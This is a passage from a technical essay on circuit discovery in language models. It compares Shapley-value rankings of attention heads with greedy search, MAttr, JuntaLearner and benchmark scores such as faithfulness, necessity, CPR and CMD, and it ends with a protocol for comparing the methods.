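This is the clearest evidence that a single ranking loses a lot. Adding also did better than removing for a similar amount of computation, and the four-head game suggests why. When adding, the researcher picks A first. With A always present, B's value drops to 0 and C's stays at 1.5, so the researcher adds C next, and the pair produces 5.5. When removing, the researcher drops D first. The values of A, B and C are still 2, 2 and 1.5, so the researcher drops C next, and the remaining pair produces only 4. Re-estimating doesn't help here because both redundant heads are still present when the researcher drops C.

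Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues also tried a version of the Banzhaf value in which every other neuron is present with probability $d$ instead of one half. They set $d$ to the network size they were aiming for. This version did better than the Shapley value with a single ranking, where the Shapley value beat random selection, but clearly worse than the Shapley value with repeated removal. It doesn't solve the basic problem either, because A's score in the four-head game becomes $4(1-d)$, or 3.1 at $d = 0.225$, and A and B both still rank above C.

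The gains didn't extend to AlexNet, a larger network. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues could only estimate values within one layer at a time, and removing the smallest weights worked slightly better. They suspect their estimates were too inaccurate for such a large game.

Components can often be selected without computing Shapley values. A greedy search measures how much each remaining head would add to the current circuit and adds the best one. Building a circuit of 26 heads from 144 this way takes about 3,400 evaluations, each over a set of prompts. Greedy removal measures leave-one-out effects in the current circuit and drops the head with the smallest effect, which takes about 10,000 evaluations to get down to 26. Both methods find a best pair in the four-head game. Greedy addition picks A and then C, while greedy removal drops D and one of the redundant heads because removing them does not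 lower the circuit's performance.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy addition reaches at least 63% of the best possible payoff for a given number of heads if adding a head never lowers the payoff and never helps more as the circuit grows. Redundant heads satisfy the second condition, but heads that help only together violate it. Suppose head P adds 3 by itself, while Q and R add 5 only when both are present. Greedy addition picks P, after which neither Q nor R adds anything by itself. Recomputed Shapley values give Q and R 2.5 each, which shows that they are worth adding even though the first won't help until the second is added.

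### Searching over sets

In the last example, the best single head is P, with a payoff of 3, and the best pair is Q and R, with a payoff of 5. The best pair doesn't contain the best single head, so no ranking of the heads can give the best circuit at both sizes. The alternative is to compare whole sets.

Testing every set is impractical because there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads from 144. A faster approach starts with the heads at the top of a Shapley ranking and tries exchanging one head in the circuit for one outside it. Exchanging B for C raises the four-head circuit's score from 4 to 5.5. For a circuit of 26 heads, one full round covers 3,068 exchanges. This corrects many errors caused by redundancy, but it can miss improvements that require changing several heads at once. Other methods learn a set directly by optimisation, without scoring its members first.

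*Hedonic Neurons* (2025) looks for groups of neurons that work together in MLP layers. It borrows the hedonic game from economics, in which players have preferences about which group they belong to. The method replaces preferences with measured interactions between neurons and searches for stable groups. These groups can make a later search easier, but they don't determine which components to keep, because a circuit should contain every member of a group whose members depend on each other but only one member of a group whose members are interchangeable.

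Any search over many sets is likely to find some that do well on the chosen prompts by luck, so the final circuit needs testing on new prompts. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues saw this effect in AlexNet. Their method appeared to beat simpler ones for networks 40% to 60% of the original size when they estimated the neurons' values on the final test data, but the advantage disappeared when they used separate data.

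## Judging circuits and cheaper methods against Shapley values

Researchers can test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, or by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. Each test measures the payoff of one coalition in the game that defines the heads' Shapley values. We can therefore work out what a circuit's Shapley values imply about its test results and what they don't determine.

### Faithfulness and necessity

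Faithfulness is the share of the full model's payoff that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Necessity is the share that disappears after ablating the circuit itself. For a circuit $S$, with payoffs measured from the fully ablated model,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{v(S)}{v(N)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus S)}{v(N)}$$

Faithfulness is what the circuit adds when all its components are added before any others, and necessity is what it adds when they are all added last. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls necessity "kill". Necessity equals 1 minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so it is low when the rest of the model can produce the behaviour on its own.

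In the four-head game, where A and B are redundant, the two tests can disagree.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity | Share of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5.5/5.5 = 100% | 1.5/5.5 = 27% | 3.5/5.5 = 64% |
| A and B | 4/5.5 = 73% | 4/5.5 = 73% | 4/5.5 = 73% |
| A only | 4/5.5 = 73% | 0/5.5 = 0% | 2/5.5 = 36% |

In every row, the Shapley share is halfway between the other two numbers. This holds for any circuit in a game whose interactions involve at most two players. We can prove this by comparing which interaction dividends each quantity includes.

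1. The circuit's payoff when it joins first includes the dividends of its members and of pairs that lie wholly inside it.
2. Its contribution when it joins last includes all of those, plus the full dividend of every pair with one member inside and one outside.
3. The sum of its members' Shapley values includes the same dividends, but only half of each pair that is partly outside.

Therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ v(S) + v(N) - v(N \setminus S) \Big]$$

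The gap between the two tests, necessity minus faithfulness before dividing by $v(N)$, is the sum of all dividends that the circuit shares with the rest of the model. For the circuit of A and C, it is 1.5 − 5.5 = −4, which is the dividend of A and B. A negative gap indicates that the rest of the model can partly replace the circuit, and a positive gap that the circuit needs components outside it. The Shapley values give only the average of the two tests, so they don't show the gap.

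The midpoint result fails for interactions among more than two heads. With the eight interchangeable heads, any one of which adds 4, a circuit containing one head has a faithfulness of 100% and a necessity of 0%. The midpoint is 50%, but the circuit's Shapley share is 12.5%. The midpoint is the circuit's Shapley share in a game with only two players, the circuit and everything else, where the circuit joins either first or last. Merging players can change their credit, but it doesn't change the circuit's total when no interaction involves more than two heads.

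### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can be necessary for a task because the whole model depends on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this with six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, on five models with two to four billion parameters. For each task, it used EAP-IG to pick the top 10% of heads and MLP layers on each of 1,000 prompts, and the circuit was the set of components picked for at least half of the prompts. It then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks with 200 new prompts per task.

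Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits. With relevance patching (RelP), which uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead of ordinary gradients, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, although removing IOI's neuron circuit didn't affect IOI. In one Llama model, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers.

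Shapley values for a single task have the same problem. An early MLP layer that every task needs can get a large share of the credit for IOI without doing anything specific to names. To correct for this, the payoff can be the share of performance kept on IOI minus the average share kept on the other tasks. By additivity, a component's value is then its credit for IOI minus its average credit on the other tasks.

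Vaidyanathan and colleagues make a similar subtraction for whole circuits. Their "net" score is a circuit's necessity for its own task minus its average necessity for others. They cap the first term at 1 and count any improvement on another task as 0. These limits prevent one large effect from hiding another, but they mean that the Shapley values for the net score can't be derived from the values for the separate tasks.

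### CPR and CMD

Most methods produce a ranking from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size. Mueller and colleagues therefore score the whole ranking in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges, their two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

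The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the logit difference that circuits produce, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is best. Both are approximated from ten circuit sizes. A circuit that leaves out heads that lower the answer's logit can have a faithfulness above 1, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD.

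Both scores are computed by adding components to the circuit in a single order, from the top of the ranking down. Each rise in the curve is the marginal contribution of the components just added. CPR gives more weight to contributions near the top of the ranking, because they raise the rest of the curve. The Shapley value averages a component's contribution over all orders, most of which differ completely from the ranking.

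A Shapley ranking therefore need not have the best CPR. In the four-head game, with a point on the curve for every size from zero to four heads, the order A, B, C, D has a CPR of 0.74, while A, C, B, D has 0.81, the highest possible. Neither curve goes above 1, so the CMDs are 0.26 and 0.19.

CPR and CMD also call for different edge rankings. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that MIB uses signed scores for CPR but absolute scores for CMD. A circuit that imitates the model needs its negative components too. They found that ranking by absolute score alone can select too many negative edges, so they reserved a minimum share of each circuit for positive ones. This often improved CMD, but the best share varied between models and tasks.

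More exact scores don't guarantee better circuits. MIB includes a method that patches every edge separately, which gives exact leave-one-out effects. On IOI, this method had the best CMD of any method in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit, and exact patching identified the right edges less well than random scores did. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the failure. They also point out that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are missing.

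### Matryoshka Attribution

Another approach is to train the ranking on the payoffs of whole circuits. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every component an initial score of 0, then repeats four steps.

1. Draw a circuit size $k$ at random from 1 to $n-1$.
2. Turn the scores into settings between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$. Component $i$ gets the setting $\sigma(s_i + c)$, where $s_i$ is its score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is whatever constant makes the sum right.
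3. Run the model with each component partly patched. A setting of 0.3 mixes 30% of its own output with 70% of its output on the corrupted prompt.
4. Adjust the scores along the gradient to increase the logit difference.

The final scores serve only to rank the components, and in the tests each component is either fully intact or fully patched. Because every circuit comes from the same ranking, each one contains all the smaller ones.

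The method, MAttr for short, starts close to the Aumann–Shapley value. All scores are equal at first, so every component has the same setting $t = k/n$, a point on the diagonal from the fully ablated to the intact model. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal the integrated gradients scores minus their mean, with each point on the path weighted by how often its $k$ is drawn. The slope of the logistic function adds a further weight of $t(1-t)$, so the middle of the path gets the most weight.

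Further training can move the ranking away from the Shapley order. Suppose partly ablated heads in the four-head game contribute in proportion to their settings. After one step, the ranking matches the Shapley order, with A and B tied for first, then C, then D. But the objective is highest for the order A, C, B, D, or the same order with A and B swapped. If A gains a slight lead, B has less left to add, so the lead tends to grow and C can move up between them. Interchangeable heads would stay tied, but real heads are unlikely to be that similar.

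As of September 2026, the edge version of MAttr led MIB's public leaderboard, which uses a private test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, MAttr beat every other method Arora and colleagues tested, including integrated gradients, exact patching and two older ways of learning a circuit.

A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits produced, on average, 5.6 times the full model's logit difference. That is a good result for finding components that promote the right answer, but such circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshooting at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. They also note that CPR mostly measures large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the components, where even a random ranking gains about 0.25, and less than 1% comes from circuits with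 under 1% of the components.

They therefore add a score called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. MAttr's advantage is smaller on this score, where it is either ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on how finely they divide the model. Sampling small circuits more often during training puts MAttr ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

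### Witnesses and JuntaLearner

MAttr searches for sets of components that work when everything else is patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead search for sets whose removal does damage, and they begin with the problem of backups. Patching the name movers in GPT-2 small had an effect of only 0.14 on the logit difference, while patching their backups had an effect of 0.74, so by this measure the backups are the more important heads.

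Philosophers discuss the same problem using an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the equivalent in a model. When they patch a set of heads, they hold some later components, called witnesses, at their outputs from the clean prompt so that the witnesses can't compensate. The effect of patching, averaged over different choices of witnesses, was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

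No Shapley value over intact and ablated heads can reproduce this result. A witness is in a third state, because it keeps its old output instead of responding to the change. In the earlier example, the name mover and the idle backup each have a Shapley value of 2. If the backup keeps its old output of 0, patching the name mover lowers the score by 4. Patching the backup leaves the score unchanged. Keeping witnesses' outputs fixed therefore identifies the head that the intact model uses.

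JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues build on this idea, learns which heads to patch. It draws sets of heads at random, patches each set, and uses gradients to make it more likely to draw damaging sets. In GPT-2 small it starts with sets of 20 heads and works down to single heads. The large sets matter because patching redundant heads does damage only when they are patched together. After training, it ranks the heads by the gradients it recorded.

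The main experiments covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score below is a test's average result over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, with anything above 1 counted as 1.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
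| Patching one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Patching one head at a time, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scores in the first row are optimistic because, for each task, they come from whichever of 24 to 76 settings scored best on the same measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner does hardly better than signed leave-one-out effects. Ignoring the sign of those effects worsens the results far more than ignoring interactions does. This counts against the expectation that averaging over coalitions makes the Shapley value better, although redundancy could still matter more on other tasks.

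JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was on Llama, where its standard setting beat every other method on each score, averaged over the tasks. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest Llama task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

Witnesses helped less than the name mover example suggests. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed during training lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the net score but reduced faithfulness and necessity. This is probably because the tests hold nothing fixed, so training with witnesses fits the ranking to conditions that differ from those of the tests.

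### Reversals between metrics

Which method performs best can depend on the choice of score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3. One rises from the smallest circuits onward, while the other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads and then overshoots.

| Score (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
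| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average on a logarithmic scale, capped at 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The same happened when they compared JuntaLearner with MAttr's published circuits on the twelve combinations of model and task in MIB. MAttr had the better CPR and capped average for faithfulness. JuntaLearner was ahead on necessity and net, and far ahead on CMD, with an average of about 0.24 against 0.92. Random rankings of edges have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in MIB's own results, so MAttr's circuits are further from the full model's behaviour than circuits chosen at random. However, MAttr's circuits weren't trained to imitate the full model, and a different loss might give different circuits.

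Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each method trains. MAttr increases $v(S)$, the payoff when the circuit joins first, which is what faithfulness measures. JuntaLearner increases $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$, the circuit's contribution when it joins last, which is what necessity measures. The Shapley value isn't tuned to either test, so we should not expect it to outperform these methods on both.

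### A size-matched score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also describe a way to score heads by sampling, without training. For each set size, they take the average effect of the sampled sets that contain a given head and subtract the average effect of those that don't. They then average these differences across set sizes. They caution that a head with no causal role may still get a nonzero score.

Head D in the four-head game shows why. It adds nothing to any coalition, but in a set of fixed size it takes the place of a head that might have added something.

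| Size of set | Average payoff with D | Average payoff without D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.17 | −3.17 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 5 | −1.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

D's score is the average of the differences, −1.83, so it violates the null player axiom. If the heads together lowered the payoff, D's score would be positive.

The score is nevertheless closely related to the Shapley value. Let $a_k$ be the average payoff of coalitions of size $k$ that contain player $i$, and $b_k$ the average for those that don't. The Shapley value compares coalitions that differ only in whether $i$ is present, so their sizes differ by one:

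$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (a_k - b_{k-1})$$

The last $a$ in this sum is $v(N)$ and the first $b$ is $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Taking these two out and pairing the remaining terms by size gives

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (a_k - b_k) = \frac{n\,\phi_i - v(N)}{n-1}$$

The left side is the size-matched score. The four heads have Shapley values of 2, 2, 1.5 and 0, and their size-matched scores are 0.83, 0.83, 0.17 and −1.83. These scores are the Shapley values shifted and stretched, so the ranking stays the same.

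This holds if the sampling covers every size from 1 to $n-1$, gives each size equal weight and uses no witnesses. The formula also works if the sampler records the damage from patching a set instead of the payoff from keeping it, since both games have the same Shapley values. Under these conditions, researchers could add the sampler's Shapley ranking to a comparison like the one above. If the sampling covers only a few sizes or uses witnesses, its ranking can differ from the Shapley ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the trained ranking in their main experiments because sampling takes a lot of compute for large models.

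### A circuit that beats the whole model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) report a case of faithfulness above 1. They gave language models a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. The payoff was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

They traced this ability to several groups of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 attention heads. About 90 "reader" heads find earlier sentences of the same kind and copy their labels. Another 24 heads, called brakes, push against the most recent label. On new prompts, removing the brakes nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label.

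Gao and Gao then kept a circuit of 79 heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with those from another prompt that used the same labels. The preference fell from 0.55 to 0.27 for familiar labels and from 1.14 to 0.67 for rare ones. With 110 more heads in the circuit, the preference exceeded the full model's by 0.89 for familiar labels and 1.26 for rare ones. The larger circuit's faithfulness, measured from the result with no heads kept, was about 230% for both kinds of label.

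This circuit includes the named brakes. The improvement comes from leaving out other late heads, which on balance also act as brakes. This would give the circuit a better score on CPR and a worse one on CMD. CPR is the right measure if the aim is to find the heads that support the answer, and CMD is right if the aim is to explain how strongly the model prefers it. The test covers only part of the computation, because Gao and Gao replaced outputs only at the last token and left all the processing of the earlier sentences intact.

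The result also depended heavily on the reference value. With the missing heads replaced by their average outputs over ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than random heads or no heads at all. A faithfulness score under that reference would not have shown which heads matter.

Their experiments give some support to leave-one-out rankings. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of 288 heads changed the preference by at most 0.12. Removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes together raised the preference by 1.90 on new prompts, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. The individual effects badly underestimated the group's effect, but ranking heads by them still identified the right ones.

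### The Shapley value as a gold baseline

The Shapley value is a reasonable gold baseline for faster methods that try to approximate it, such as sampling methods and KernelSHAP. Attribution patching estimates leave-one-out effects instead, so a large difference from the Shapley values would not show that its estimates were wrong.

It could also mean that a Shapley ranking yields the best circuits, which the four-head game shows isn't always true. The comparisons by Arora and colleagues and by Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't include a Shapley ranking. The experiments that do, such as those by Held and Yang and by Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues, mostly concern pruning, and simpler or repeated methods sometimes did better. The closest test on MIB's tasks is *Circuit Fingerprints*, whose circuits never beat EAP-IG's on CMD, but it uses Shapley values only to divide credit within each head.

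Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy search MIB normally uses to build a circuit with an exact method for choosing the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The totals rose significantly, but faithfulness hardly changed, a problem that would affect Shapley values as much as any other score. They blame inaccurate scores, but even exact scores might not help when edges interact.

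Methods that need less compute also disagree with each other. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the scores from EAP-IG and RelP had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the components in either method's circuit for the same task, 23% were in both, compared with 56% for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.36, they can't both have a correlation above about 0.82 with any third ranking, including the Shapley ranking. Comparing each method with Shapley values would show which one agrees with them more, but a separate test would be needed to show which one finds better circuits.

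Much of the disagreement between methods may be about MLP layers. Arora and colleagues compared MAttr with several gradient methods and found that the weaker ones ranked attention heads much as MAttr did but ranked MLP layers differently. An experiment that treats only attention heads as players could therefore make the methods look more alike than they are.

### The impossibility theorem

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) supports a broader objection. As Arora and colleagues summarize it, any attribution method that is complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity includes additivity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

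A feature's credit doesn't determine whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the reference. The functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a credit of 1 in each case. But at the input, their slopes are 1 and −1, respectively.

The example holds only if the model is nonlinear between the reference and the input, because in a linear model you could work out the slope from the credit. The question must also be about local changes, and the person answering it must have only the credits, since someone who could run the model again would try a slightly larger value.

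Games over heads have a similar problem, although a head is either intact or ablated. In an earlier example, one head does harm only when its partner is absent. Its Shapley value is −1, but its leave-one-out effect is +1. A head that always lowers the payoff by 1 also has a Shapley value of −1, but its leave-one-out effect is −1. So we can't tell from the Shapley value alone whether removing a head from the intact model would help.

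Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to MAttr. The first is that MAttr produces only a ranking, which stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so its scores don't have to satisfy completeness. This defence is weak by itself, because discarding the total from a list of Shapley values also leaves only a ranking and adds no information about the model.

Their second reason is better, and they consider it more important. MAttr trains directly on the quantity the researcher cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A researcher who wants leave-one-out effects can follow the same advice without any training by measuring them directly.

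A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the theorem shows such methods can fail but doesn't show that they usually do. For instance, when interactions involve at most two heads, a circuit's Shapley values determine the average of its faithfulness and necessity. How close real models come to this condition is an empirical question.

### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair test of the Shapley value would use the same components, prompts and ablations for every method.

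1. **Choose a small set of players.** Pool the highest-ranked components from all the methods, keep about 15, and leave the rest of the model intact. Evaluating every coalition then takes about 3.3 million runs for 100 prompts. The results also show which coalition of each size has the highest payoff, which is a better standard for circuit selection than any ranking.

2. **Fix the reference values, the target and the foil.** Every method should use the same ones, and so should the final tests. Otherwise, a method could win just because its ablation resembles the one in the test.

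3. **Compute the values with intervals.** With 15 players the values are exact for each prompt, so the intervals need to cover only variation between prompts. For all 144 heads, sample joining orders instead and include the sampling error. Nikankin and colleagues show why this matters: in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores for IOI changed sign between ten resamples of the data. To calculate an interval, they divide the standard deviation across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. That standard deviation already estimates the standard error of the score, so with ten resamples their intervals are about three times too narrow.

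4. **Measure rank agreement.** Compare each method with the Shapley values using a rank correlation and the overlap of the top few components, and keep the signs of the scores. Include signed leave-one-out effects and a random ranking. Splitting the prompts in half and comparing the two sets of Shapley values shows how much agreement is possible given the noise.

5. **Test the circuits on new prompts.** Report faithfulness and necessity at every size, since a single number can hide redundancy. Compare each circuit with random sets that contain the same number of heads and MLP layers, and measure the damage to other tasks.

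The Shapley value would deserve to be called a gold baseline for circuit discovery if the methods that agreed with it most in step 4 also did best in step 5. If agreement with leave-one-out effects predicted the step 5 results equally well, those effects would be enough, and they take less compute to measure.
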